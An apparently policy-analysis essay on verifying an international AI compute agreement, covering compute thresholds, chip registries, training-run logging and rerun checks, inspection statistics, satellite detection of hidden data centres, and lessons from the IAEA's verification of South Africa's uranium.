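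MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) uses a simpler method. For each level of capability, the author took the models from 2023 to 2025 that had reached it with the least compute so far and fitted a line through them. The median slope implies progress of 16-fold a year, and a weighted average implies 60-fold. The author forecast 20-fold for the following year, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 200. A commenter on the forum LessWrong accepted that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls 16- to 26-fold a year, but thought this overstated algorithmic progress. Epoch AI warns that such lines often rest on a handful of points and have occasionally produced absurd results, such as 30,000-fold a year. The Epoch author's best guess, including post-training, is tenfold, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 50.

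*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) provides contrary evidence. Its experiments compare the transformer, the design behind current language models, with the older design it replaced. According to Epoch AI, the transformer needed 6.3 times less compute in runs of 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times less at 3 × 10¹⁶, so its advantage grew with the size of the run. Extrapolated to 10²³ FLOP, the paper's results imply an efficiency gain of about 2.2-fold a year.

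| Estimate | g per year | Years until k = 10 fits | Years until k = 100 fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | 2.2 | 2.9 | 5.7 |
| Ho's 2024 paper | 3 | 2.1 | 4.2 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6 | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| MIRI, median slope | 16 | 0.8 | 1.7 |
| MIRI, weighted average | 60 | 0.6 | 1.1 |

I would not put much weight on any single row.

 

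Ho and colleagues give a range for g from 1, at which the ceiling never erodes, to 50, at which a tenfold margin lasts seven months. There are also reasons to think that g would change once an agreement was in force. If much of the past gain came from designs that improve efficiency only in larger runs, a ceiling that stopped runs from growing would also slow efficiency gains, and so would erode more slowly. But the experiments behind this idea stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP, and the paper extrapolates their results to runs five orders of magnitude larger.

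Epoch AI attributes much of the progress to better data, including text generated by stronger models. An early example of learning from a stronger model is DistilBERT, a small model that kept 97 per cent of its teacher's capabilities for about 3 per cent of the training compute. Under an agreement, older models above the ceiling could serve as teachers, so developers might quickly reproduce those models' abilities below it. They would have no such teacher for an ability that no model has yet. MIRI's 60-fold figure measures how fast developers catch up with existing abilities, so it probably overstates how fast a ceiling would stop protecting against new ones.

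The research restrictions in the MIRI draft are meant to lower g. Because t depends on the logarithm of g, cutting yearly progress from sixfold to about 2.4-fold would double every waiting time in that row. Each year of negotiation makes a ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP harder to agree to, because the largest training runs move further above it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that the compute used in these runs grows about fivefold a year.

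### Compute that the threshold misses

A developer can also improve a finished model's answers by letting it compute for longer on each question. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that this could raise a model trained below a threshold to the level of models above it. However, a model of GPT-4's generation could probably not make good use of 100,000 times its usual inference compute. Counting inference compute toward the threshold would be awkward because it is used one question at a time after training has ended. The paper instead suggests one threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP of pre-training and a lower one, perhaps 10²⁴, for models that have had further training to benefit from long computation. Inspectors would then have to judge the purpose of that training, and the threshold would lose some of the simplicity that makes it attractive.

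Distributed training weakens the limit on clusters more than the limit on runs. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP uses the same total compute wherever the chips are, but a hundred separate clusters of 16 H100s could finish it in 18 days if they worked together without losing efficiency. To try to prevent this, Scher and colleagues count chips as one cluster if they share a site, if the connections between their host machines exceed 25 gigabits per second, or if they work on a task together. The hundred clusters would therefore be illegal, but an inspector would have to notice that they were cooperating. A cap on total memory also makes it harder to train large models on small clusters. Koopmanschap and Barten expect better methods for training over slow connections to make any given threshold harder to maintain.

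Cheaper hardware has a similar effect. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, which is why the drafters expect few private owners to be affected. Heim and Koessler cite a doubling of performance per dollar every 2.1 years. At that rate, the same capacity would cost about $50,000 after seven years, and many more people could afford it. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, conclude that monitoring has to cover more compute over time or cover a large amount from the start.

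### How a number hardens

Nobody has yet seen a compute agreement's threshold become hard to change, but domestic rules suggest how it could happen. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but later that year California passed a frontier AI law that uses the same number to define the models it covers. If dozens of parties wrote a treaty's threshold into their own laws, negotiators who changed the treaty would still have to wait for each legislature to amend its law.

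Firms plan around limits too. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted exports to China of chips that exceeded limits on both processing speed and the speed of connections to other chips. NVIDIA then sold Chinese customers the A800 and H800, versions with slower connections that kept them under the limit. Developers under a compute agreement would presumably buy hardware and schedule runs to finish just below the ceiling. They would then have a financial interest in keeping the ceiling where it was.

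Inspection would probably make the limit on clusters harder to change than the limit on training runs. Lowering the training limit from 10²⁴ to 10²³ FLOP would change which runs inspectors approved but not where the chips were. Lowering the cluster limit from 16 to 8 H100-equivalents, which Scher and colleagues think may become necessary, would require inspectors to search again for chips, this time in clusters that are harder to find, and declared facilities would need more space to hold them.

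### Plutonium and computers

The IAEA plans its inspections around an older threshold, the "significant quantity", which is roughly the amount of nuclear material that might be enough for a state to make a nuclear explosive. For plutonium this is 8 kg, a value the agency has used since the 1970s. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kg. In 1995 Thomas Cochran and Christopher Paine of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, argued that a competent designer would need far less and that the IAEA should cut its values to one-eighth of their existing levels. The IAEA has kept the 8 kg figure, which its defenders say allows for material lost in manufacture and concerns a state's first, simple weapon.

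American export controls on computers changed often by comparison. In 1998 exporters had to notify the government before selling China or Russia a computer rated above 2,000 million theoretical operations per second. By 2002 Presidents Clinton and Bush had raised the limit in several steps to 190,000 million, and in 2006 the Commerce Department replaced the unit of measurement.

The three-question test explains part of the difference. Other values were technically feasible in both cases, but changing the plutonium figure would have been more disruptive. The IAEA uses the significant quantity to decide how often inspectors visit and how much missing material they must be able to detect. At a plant that separates 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, a measurement error of one per cent is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. If the significant quantity were 1 kg, the same error would be eighty of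 them, and the agency would have to pay for much more inspection or admit that it fell even further short of its goal. A licensing officer who checks a computer's rating against a limit has no such system to rebuild. The third question remains unsettled for the plutonium figure, because states with nuclear industries still want inspections to be cheap, and that interest alone might explain why the figure has lasted.

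Leaving the two thresholds unrevised also has different effects. The amount of plutonium needed for a bomb does not fall threefold each year, so the 8 kg figure is about as accurate as it was in the 1970s. But an unrevised limit on computers would soon have covered ordinary office machines. Manufacturers could see that they were losing sales, so they lobbied for a higher limit.

A licensing threshold for AI might follow the same path as the computer limits. As compute became cheaper, more small firms would cross the threshold and press governments to raise it. A ceiling like MIRI's would become outdated as fast as the computer limits did, but it would become more permissive, and no company would lose sales if the number stayed the same. Governments can tighten a limit under those conditions, as the US Commerce Department did in October 2023 when it rewrote its year-old chip rules to cover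 the A800 and H800. But that was one government acting on its own authority, mainly against foreign buyers. To lower a shared ceiling, the United States and China would both have to agree to tighten a limit on their own companies, unless the original agreement already contained a schedule for lowering it.

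## Verifying declared chips and training runs

Whatever threshold the parties choose, inspectors at a declared data centre need to check whether its chips are the ones the state reported and whether those chips did the work the operator says they did. Checking the chips is mostly bookkeeping and could start soon after the agreement is signed. It is much harder to check the work if a government is determined to cheat, and some of the candidate methods would be harder to replace than others.

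### From the factory to the rack

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a directory, trusted by all parties, that records who owns each AI chip. A chip's record begins at the fabrication plant, where machines print many processors onto one silicon wafer. Inspectors can film the key machines and count the wafers, but they cannot work out the number of working chips from that count, because some processors on every wafer are defective. If a plant cuts 60 processors from each wafer and reports that 20 failed when only 17 did, it leaves three working chips per wafer off the record, or 30,000 across 10,000 wafers. Inspectors would therefore also have to see the rejects destroyed.

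A packaging plant then joins each good processor to its memory. Wafers and loose processors change hands at this stage, and if any disappear, Shavit would make the last recorded holder responsible. Each finished chip has a unique number burned into it, and the directory lists that number with the owner's name.

Each time a chip is resold, its registry entry changes. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, suggest using customs data to trace shipments. Their precedent is Blue Lantern, an American programme in which officials check arms exports before licensing, before shipment and after delivery. When the chip reaches a data centre, an inspector could confirm its number and position and put it under camera surveillance. The inspectorate then asks to see chips chosen at random. The operator has to produce each chip with the right number,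 which shows that nobody has secretly sold it, and the inspector checks it for signs of tampering.

Random checks of this kind require a list of individual chips, whereas the register in the MIRI draft covers types, quantities and locations. Converting that register later would mean reading and confirming the serial number of every chip already in service. Recording serial numbers from the start avoids this, and officials can still count the chips if the parties only want totals.

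Chips sold before the agreement are the hardest to account for, because nobody monitored their production. Inspectors would have to compare owners' declarations with old sales records, and an owner could claim that missing chips had broken. Shavit proposes investigating any large loss of chips.

### Whether the supply chain will stay concentrated

Tracking production is feasible because few factories can make AI chips and their key components. In 2023 Shavit counted fewer than two dozen plants in the world that could make processors at 14 nanometres or below, the manufacturing standard that efficient AI chips need. Besides ASML's lithography machines and TSMC's processors, high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging are also bottlenecks. High-bandwidth memory consists of stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and supply it with data. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and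 Micron in the United States make nearly all of it. Ordinary packaging is widespread, but only a few plants, chiefly TSMC's, can do the advanced kind that joins the processor to this memory.

With several bottlenecks, inspectors can check one count against another. If memory makers had sold enough stacks for five million processors but packaging plants reported only four million, someone would have to explain the difference.

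The concentration may not last in its present form. American export controls give China a strong reason to build every stage itself, and Chinese firms are now working on memory and lithography as well as processors. Shavit expects other countries to notice a new plant by monitoring sales of lithography equipment, which would not work for a country that made its own. But advanced plants would still be huge, expensive and few. Two concentrated supply chains, one of them under Chinese control, are the more likely outcome, and inspectors would need access to both. In that case, inspectors could still use the bottlenecks to count chips after governments could no longer use them to deny chips to anyone. A tracking system that relied only on the records of ASML and TSMC would need rebuilding.

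### Following a declared run

Suppose a company declares a training run below the ceiling. During the run, each chip's memory holds part of the model's parameters. Under Shavit's scheme, the chip's firmware (its built-in control software) pauses the chip at random moments and copies those parameters to storage. It also computes a hash of them, a short code that in practice only this exact data could produce. The company keeps the copy, while the hash stays on the chip or goes to a server that the inspectorate trusts. The moments are random because a company that could predict them could load harmless parameters just before each copy.

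The company also keeps a transcript of the run, which contains the settings, the training data in order, and checkpoints (complete copies of the model saved at regular intervals). When an inspector selects a chip and reads its hashes, the company must provide a transcript of the training that produced the hashed parameters.

To find out whether the transcript is genuine, the inspectorate could repeat the whole run, but that would take as much compute as the original. Instead it picks a few pairs of neighbouring checkpoints. It starts from the first of each pair, Wᵢ, trains on the declared data for k steps, and compares its own result W′ with the company's next checkpoint:

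‖Wᵢ₊ₖ − W′ᵢ₊ₖ‖ < ε.

The distance between the two must be smaller than ε, a tolerance needed because identical training steps give slightly different results on real hardware. If a run has 10,000 segments, repeating 300 of them uses three per cent of the original compute. Shavit thinks developers would accept a one per cent overhead much more readily than a 20 per cent one.

The reruns take place in a "trusted cluster", a small data centre that both sides have vetted and that has no outside connection. The company's model and data go in, and only the verdict comes out.

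The rerun test is the least secure part of the scheme. It comes from "proof-of-learning", a method for settling who owns a model, which researchers have found ways to defeat. A government hiding a violation would be harder to catch than a model thief, because it knows the true transcript and might use more compute on a forgery than on the run itself. Shavit leaves a secure version as an open problem.

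He suggests some partial defences. One is to make the company log a hash of its settings and data before training starts, when it cannot yet know which parameters the chips will record. It is unclear how to do this for reinforcement learning, which developers now use heavily for reasoning models, when the training data are generated during the run. Another is to require every run to start from random parameters that inspectors can reproduce, so that nobody can declare one long run as several short ones. But post-training always starts from a finished model. To enforce a separate limit on post-training, such as the one in the MIRI draft, inspectors would have to trace that model's history too.

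The same chips also run climate models and other scientific work, and Shavit knew of no straightforward way to distinguish these jobs from training. Until somebody finds one, he would leave a share of chips outside the logging system.

### How many chips to check

Suppose one per cent of the chips on a register have taken part in a forbidden run. One random check misses them with probability 0.99, and 300 independent checks all miss them with probability 0.99³⁰⁰, or 0.049. The probability of finding at least one is therefore

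1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95.

This result depends on several assumptions.

- The register is complete. Chips that are not on it have no chance of selection.
- The operator cannot predict or influence which chips inspectors choose.
- A check of a misused chip always reveals the misuse. If it did so only half the time, the probability would fall to 78 per cent.
- The evidence is still there when the inspector arrives.

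The calculation allows inspectors to pick the same chip twice, which hardly matters for a large stock. It gives 300 checks whatever the size of the stock, but this relies on the assumed one per cent, which becomes less realistic as the stock grows. In a stock of a million H100s, one per cent is 10,000 chips. At peak speed, 32 of them could complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in a year, and 300 checks would have about a 1 in 100 chance of finding any of those 32.

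Shavit's formula starts from the size of the run instead. In slightly simplified form, the number of checks needed over the length of the run is

N = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − v × m / C),

where p is the desired probability of detection, C the number of chips on the register, m the smallest number that could complete the run in the time available, and v the chance that a chip used in the run has logged at least one copy of the parameters. He assumes one copy every ten days on average and a check on the logs every 30 days, which gives v = 1 − e⁻³, or 95 per cent. The table applies the formula to year-long runs on H100s, for a 90 per cent chance of detection.

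| Chips on the register | Checks a year, 10²⁴ FLOP | Checks a year, 10²⁵ FLOP | Checks a year, 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 76 | 7 | Run not possible |
| 100,000 | 7,600 | 760 | 7 |
| 10 million | 760,000 | 76,000 | 760 |

Strictly speaking, the guarantee covers only runs at least twice the threshold, because parameters copied before a run crosses the threshold are not evidence of a violation.

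The last row matters most for an international agreement. A government could have many companies contribute a few chips each, so Shavit would treat the world's stock as if it had a single owner. He assumes that one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year. At that rate, a ceiling of 10²⁵ FLOP would take 76 inspectors, and the MIRI ceiling of 10²⁴ would take 760. The IAEA had about 280 inspectors in 2021. Because lowering a ceiling tenfold multiplies the checks by ten, an inspectorate staffed for one ceiling might be too small for a lower one.

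### Inspectors, external devices and the chips themselves

Shavit's scheme relies on the chip to record its own activity. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) offers alternatives among its six "layers" of verification: security features in the chip, devices that read network traffic, sensors that measure quantities such as power, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. Each layer could in principle expose any violation without the others. The paper rates the layers by judgement, drawing on published research and 18 expert interviews, because engineers had yet to build or test many of the devices.

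The table adds on-site inspectors, whom Baker and colleagues treat as a supplement, and combines the two layers that depend on employees. Most of its estimates date from 2024 and 2025.

| Method | What it can show | What it reveals | Readiness | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors and cameras | Which chips are on site, and whether anyone has moved or opened them | The site's layout and stock | Usable now | Time to hire staff and agree on access |
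| On-chip features | Which code, data and model a chip used | Possibly only a pass or fail | In some chips, but probably not secure against a state | A new generation of chips, and perhaps replacement of old ones |
| Network taps | Whether traffic between chips fits the declared work | A sample of the traffic, to a vetted device | At the design stage | Under two years for one version, then installation |
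| Power sensors with reruns | Roughly how much work the chips did, and whether declared results are reproducible | Power data, and the model inside a trusted cluster | Simple sensors, but unsolved analysis | A few years |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Anything employees know | Whatever they disclose | Usable now | Short |
| National intelligence | Potentially any violation, without the state's consent | Nothing by consent | In use | None |

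On-chip features give the most direct evidence. They rely on "secure boot", which restricts a chip to approved system software. The chip can then sign a certificate stating which code and data produced a given model. "Confidential computing" also lets one party run an agreed test on another's model without seeing the model. The UK AI Security Institute has piloted this with the AI developer Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined. Some on-chip designs can also enforce an agreement by blocking forbidden work.

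The difficulty is keeping the chip secure. Baker and colleagues report that in 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security module. An AI chip is harder to protect than such a module because designers prioritize speed and the inspected state keeps the chip in its own building. In a 2026 summary of its earlier work, MIRI still warns that a well-resourced attacker could extract a chip's secret key and use it to fake the chip's location.

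External devices avoid part of this problem, since the parties can vet a simple sensor more easily than an AI processor. Power measurements support what Baker and colleagues call compute accounting, in which an analyst uses the declared work to estimate how long the chips should have taken and how much electricity they should have used. If they took longer or used more, they may also have done undeclared work. The estimate is never exact, and an error of one per cent at a site with 100,000 H100s leaves the work of 1,000 chips unexplained, enough to reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 29 days at ordinary efficiency.

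Network taps could be more precise, but capturing all the traffic between chips would require manufacturers to redesign networking hardware that is sometimes in the same package as the chip. Taps are also useless on encrypted traffic unless the operator shares the key.

Employees may know about violations that no instrument records. OpenAI's GPT-4 paper lists 287 contributors, and Google DeepMind's Gemini paper lists 1,254. A violator could use a small, closely watched team instead, and this will become easier as AI takes over more of the engineering.

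Published estimates of when such verification could work differ mostly because they assume different levels of access. Harack, Trager and colleagues conclude in *Verification for International AI Governance* that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today but could after about five years of serious effort. That would mean installing special-purpose verification hardware and building a data centre that both sides trust. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart consider verification of many agreements feasible even at short notice, because physical inspections could make up for missing technology. Such inspections need much more political will, and Scher and Thiergart agree that most technical methods need years of research.

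An agreement adopted in a crisis would therefore have to start with inspectors, cameras and interviews. These can establish where the chips are but reveal much less about what the chips compute. The MIRI draft addresses this gap by requiring that any chips inspectors cannot verify be switched off.

### How the first method could become permanent

What follows about lock-in is again an inference, from how the hardware works and from the theory of increasing returns.

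The installed chips would be the most expensive obstacle. Manufacturers can correct some firmware after a sale, but usually not a flaw in the circuits. By one estimate that Baker and colleagues cite, NVIDIA shipped nearly four million data-centre processors of all types in 2023 alone. Replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. If someone found a flaw in a chip feature that the agreement relied on, governments would probably patch what they could and leave the rest unfixed. A state that had found the flaw first would have a reason to oppose replacing the chips.

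Chip design schedules would add to the delay. Engineers settle a chip's main features long before it goes on sale, so a change to the standard would take years to reach data centres. Older chips there would still follow the previous version, and inspectors would have to work with both.

Both sides would have to examine the design and manufacture of each supplier's device before approving it. A competitor with a better product would have to go through the same process as the company already approved.

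Staff would adapt more easily than hardware, but any change of method would make some of their skills obsolete and years of existing records hard to compare with new ones.

### Preparing chips early

There is a serious case for starting soon, despite the risks that favor waiting. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) argues that early preparation could reduce the main difficulties of verification to ones that states have already managed with nuclear weapons. He recommends developing affordable ways to verify chips without exposing secrets, and building a first verification system that is incomplete but easy to extend. He points out that all the strongest nuclear verification systems followed weaker ones.

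Shavit adds that the sooner manufacturers build in the necessary features, the more chips will have them, and the more design generations there will be in which to find mistakes. Each year of delay also adds millions of chips without these features, which inspectors may never be able to check.

The danger is that an early standard would rest on chip security that experts already consider weak, and that governments would certify it because it was the only one available. Baker's argument does not require governments to certify such a standard, because he wants an initial system with flexible powers and the preparation he describes is largely research.

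A permanent identity number, protected storage for a secret key, tamper resistance and a requirement for signed firmware would be useful on a chip under almost any later verification method. Shavit expects customers to want much of this anyway, to protect expensive models from theft. Researchers have not settled what the chip should record, how often, or how inspectors should check it, so this procedure should stay in firmware or external devices that the parties can change.

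The choice of who approves the chips' firmware may or may not be reversible. At present, the manufacturer usually does this. Baker and colleagues think it may be possible to transfer this authority to a verifier by revoking the old cryptographic keys. If the chips did not allow this, whoever held the keys at the time of manufacture might keep control for as long as the chips were in use. For an agreement between the United States and China, that could matter more than any detail of the logging.

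### Methods that do not depend on the chip

Methods that work outside the chip seem the obvious way to keep options open, because the parties can add sensors to existing data centres, replace them when better ones appear, and use them on chips with poor security. One such device is a secure processor that sits beside the AI chip and monitors it. Scher and Thiergart estimate that engineers could design and test it in under two years.

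Some of these methods depend on the chip more than they appear to. Analysts have to learn how much power each type of chip uses for each type of work, and repeat this for every new chip model. A trusted cluster needs hardware that can reproduce the operator's results, ideally chips of the same kind. The strongest network taps require changes to equipment that manufacturers design together with the chip, so these taps would be about as hard to replace as an on-chip feature.

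A limit on the connections between groups of chips depends less on what happens inside the chip. In an example from Scher and Thiergart, 128 chips have fast links to each other but only a slow link to the outside, which is fast enough for answering users' questions but too slow for efficient training with other groups. Inspectors can check these links without seeing any code. However, 128 H100s running at 40 per cent of their peak speed reach 10²⁴ FLOP on their own in about seven and a half months. The limit would therefore suit the MIRI ceiling much less well than a ceiling of 10²⁵ FLOP, which the same chips would need more than six years to reach.

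Measurement error limits power sensors in a similar way. Baker and colleagues therefore see external devices as most useful early in an agreement, while dangerous training still takes so much compute that small errors do not matter. On-chip methods could replace them later if they have withstood serious attempts to break them.

Whether the parties could make that switch would depend partly on how they had written the first requirement. If the agreement named a particular device, replacing it would require an amendment, which any Council member could veto under the MIRI rules. If the agreement instead limited how much computing could remain unexplained, and certified each device for only a few years, the parties could adopt a better method without amending the treaty.

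## Finding undeclared compute

Even perfect checks on declared chips cover only the chips that someone has declared. A state could register nine-tenths of its hardware, pass every inspection and break the agreement with the rest. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore start from the principle that any computing capacity large enough for a violation must be under monitoring, and they derive three tasks from it:

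- keep monitored chips from misuse;
- bring new chips under monitoring;
- find existing chips outside it.

If inspectors track every new chip from the factory to a monitored site, the hidden stock of chips cannot grow, so they need to search for it only once, when the agreement begins. They would have to keep searching for as long as the agreement lasts if chips leak out of the supply chain.

### The task that fails first

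Koopmanschap and Barten sorted the measures in eight proposals and found 15 kinds for preventing misuse of monitored chips, 11 for controlling new chips and only 8 for finding hidden ones. The proposals by Aguirre and by Al Ramiah and colleagues contain none of those eight. The count is rough because some measures fit more than one category. For example, Koopmanschap and Barten list challenge inspections under misuse of monitored chips, although a party could also request one at a suspected undeclared site. Moving one or two such measures would not change the order.

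The imbalance matters because finding hidden chips is also the task that gets hardest as the threshold falls. A lower threshold means more monitored sites and higher costs, but inspectors can still check each monitored chip and, in the worst case, have the power cut. New chips come from a handful of factories, which governments could close if tracking failed. But a smaller hidden data centre looks more like an ordinary building, and there are more ordinary buildings of that size to rule out.

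*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking chips rather than searching for secret data centres, partly for this reason and partly because distributed training can spread one run across many modest sites.

### Known owners, unknown locations

Most AI chips have a known owner. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, or 78 per cent, to the company that owns them. These figures are probably in H100-equivalents, since The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reports that Epoch AI estimated the world total at just over 15 million of those in January. Tracing works this well because a few companies own most of the compute. Epoch AI attributes about two-thirds of it to Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Oracle, all American firms that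 publish accounts.

Of the other 4.5 million chips, 1.12 million belong to Chinese customers, counted as one group, and 3.36 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these chips, leaving about a million unaccounted for.

Knowing who owns chips also doesn't reveal where they are. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* relies on company disclosures and analysts' estimates, and it tracks who owns chips, not who uses them. Epoch AI keeps a separate catalogue of large data centres and their locations, which it compiles from permits, company documents and satellite images. When Koopmanschap and Barten wrote, the catalogued sites held only 15 per cent of the 20.2 million chips.

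The 15 per cent figure is already dated. Epoch AI's *AI Data Centers* covered 75 sites on 4 August 2026, and a later count by Epoch AI covers 96. The five largest by computing capacity together hold 4.4 million H100-equivalents, more than the 3 million that the 15 per cent represented. The world's stock has grown too, so the present share is uncertain. Epoch AI also expects to miss some sites. In 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, it warns that some never appear in the news or in any database, and that the many data centres below 100 megawatts (MW) could add up to a significant amount of compute.

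### What satellites can detect

A state can search for the remaining sites by satellite without the other state's consent. Whether it can recognise a facility depends mainly on the building's cooling equipment, which changes with the facility's size. The table combines Koopmanschap and Barten's figures with the time each facility would need for a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the MIRI ceiling, at 40 per cent utilisation.

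| H100-equivalents | Power | Typical cooling equipment | Data centres of at least this size worldwide | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled plant | 335 to 1,325 | 2.9 days |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, as on hospitals and hotels | Between the other two estimates | 29 days |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | 10,000 to 30,000 | 9.5 months |

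A facility with 10,000 H100-equivalents fits on about 2,000 square metres, and buildings that small rarely need cooling towers. In the United States, 3 per cent of commercial buildings up to 18,500 square metres have one, compared with 43 per cent of larger buildings. Cooling equipment for 10,000 H100-equivalents therefore looks unusual on such a small building, but equipment for 1,000 does not.

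Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites detect data centres reliably above about 10 MW and may fail below that. Their evidence is a test by Joshua Clymer, who built a classifier to detect data centres. It recognised every one above 10 MW in his sample and missed all four below, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. But a method that recognised half of all small data centres would still miss four in a row one time in sixteen. And because the sample contained nothing between 3.2 and 10 MW, the real limit could be well below 10 MW. A search of a whole country would also produce false alarms. If a classifier wrongly flagged one in a thousand ordinary buildings, inspectors searching a million buildings would have to rule out a thousand sites.

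Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their figure of 10,000 H100-equivalents rests on this single open analysis, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. Agencies can combine images with other evidence. Baker and colleagues suggest using documents from suppliers of specialised data-centre components, social media posts and news reports to help inspectors decide where to look. Electricity records could help if utilities cooperated, though cryptocurrency mines also draw large, steady loads, and there are 137 known mines in the United States alone. But all these estimates hold only if nobody is trying to hide the facility. Concealment widens the uncertainty so much that Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents.

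Satellites are less useful for enforcing stricter limits on cluster size. Miotti and colleagues would ban clusters above roughly 10,000 H100s, which is about the size that satellites can recognise. The MIRI draft's limit of 16 H100-equivalents is about 600 times lower, so enforcing it would depend almost entirely on records, declarations and people who know where the chips are.

### The first inventory

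For chips that already exist when an agreement begins, inspectors can draw up a balance:

undeclared chips = chips produced − chips declared − chips scrapped.

An error of one per cent in the production total would leave about 200,000 H100-equivalents unaccounted for. Some might be in a secret data centre, some might be broken, and some might never have existed. If inspectors cannot tell which at the outset, finding out gets harder as sellers delete invoices, firms close and employees move on. The chips eventually wear out, but inspectors may still be unsure about them after that, because nobody can show that a chip has failed without knowing where it is.

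### South Africa's uranium

The IAEA faced this problem in South Africa, which had secretly built six nuclear weapons and dismantled them before joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991. South Africa declared its nuclear material under its new safeguards agreement, including several hundred kilograms of enriched uranium, and other governments asked the agency to verify that nothing was missing. Inspectors had just learned from Iraq's undeclared programme that accurate accounts of declared material were not enough. In *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a set of interviews published by the American government laboratory PNNL, former inspectors recall distinguishing the "correctness" of a declaration (everything on the list is there) from its "completeness" (nothing is missing from the list).

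They began with a balance for uranium-235, the isotope that enrichment concentrates:

uranium-235 in the feed = uranium-235 in the enriched product + uranium-235 in the depleted uranium + losses.

If the government had kept back any enriched uranium, the declared amounts of uranium-235 would add up to less than the amount in the feed. But far more uranium-235 was in the depleted uranium, stored in over 270 cylinders, than in the highly enriched product. Stumpf (1995), who had chaired the committee that oversaw the dismantling, explains that the plant's operators had not measured the depleted uranium accurately, because it was worth so little. To use invented numbers, if the cylinders held 1,000 kg of uranium-235 and the measurements were accurate to 5 per cent, 50 kg could be missing undetected.

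The inspectors therefore also estimated how much the main plant could have produced. They reconstructed 15 years of operation with hand calculators, using feed and product registers, records of which sections had been running, and electricity consumption since 1980. Agencies from several countries dated the ink on sample documents to check that the records were genuine. The reconstruction depended partly on luck. The IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992) notes that safeguards agreements required states to keep such records for only five years, but many of South Africa's went back to the mid-1970s.

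South Africa was unusually cooperative, letting inspectors visit every site they asked to see, including some with no declared nuclear role. *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament* (Kelley, 2023) describes two agreed exceptions: inspectors could not investigate foreign suppliers or the military systems for delivering the weapons. Because of the exception for suppliers, inspectors never saw the shipping documents for imported uranium that had not been under safeguards.

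In September 1992 the IAEA reported that it had found no evidence that South Africa's declaration was incomplete, but this fell well short of showing that it was complete. The balances for both enrichment plants showed apparent discrepancies, and six months later President F. W. de Klerk announced that the country had once had nuclear weapons. His announcement did not strictly contradict the report, because the uranium from the weapons was in the declared stock. Stumpf also argues that the treaty covers only what a state does after joining. One former inspector says that the agency would have had to raise the matter anyway, since the stock was too large to be fuel for a research reactor. Still, the 1992 report describes a visit to the desert site where South Africa had dug two shafts for nuclear tests, and it mentions a storage building and a concrete ramp but no shafts.

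The IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993), written after four more visits, found it "reasonable to conclude" that the main plant's declared output was consistent with its records. The discrepancy at the second plant was still unresolved. Nobody could say how much natural and depleted uranium had gone into the weapons programme, because officials had thought of it as ordinary metal and kept no accounts. The government had also destroyed most of the programme's classified documents by the day before de Klerk's speech. The IAEA did not formally conclude until 2010 that all of South Africa's nuclear material was in peaceful use or otherwise accounted for, and work on some of the waste lasted until 2012. According to Kelley, the agency's own records of its day-to-day work in South Africa disappeared in the late 1990s, and someone shredded the ones that turned up in 2008.

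This was close to a best case, because the programme was small, its records were detailed and the government wanted to be believed. AI chips have many more owners in many more countries, and some owners will not want to cooperate. Chips are easier to track than uranium in one respect, because inspectors can identify each one by its serial number.

The worst gaps in South Africa's nuclear records involved material that seemed too cheap to track. Older AI chips could create the same problem. If the compute needed to train a dangerous model keeps falling, then in ten years a cluster that nobody bothers to list today could be large enough to train one.

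### What cannot wait

An incomplete inventory would be hard to correct later because the evidence disappears, and it is already disappearing while no agreement exists. This is not path dependence in Pierson's sense, because the problem arises even if nobody invests in the gap or adapts to it.

Production records would cost the least to save. Governments could order chip designers, factories, memory makers and resellers to start keeping their production and sales data now, and could drop the requirement if no agreement followed. The five-year retention period that applied in South Africa would be too short.

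Baseline declarations also become less useful the longer they are delayed, since millions of new chips enter use each year. A government that did not want to reveal its count could deposit a hash of it, which would fix the figures without disclosing them, and publish the details once an agreement was in force. The count might be false, but a government that committed to a detailed list before knowing which records inspectors would obtain would find it harder to make a false list match those records.

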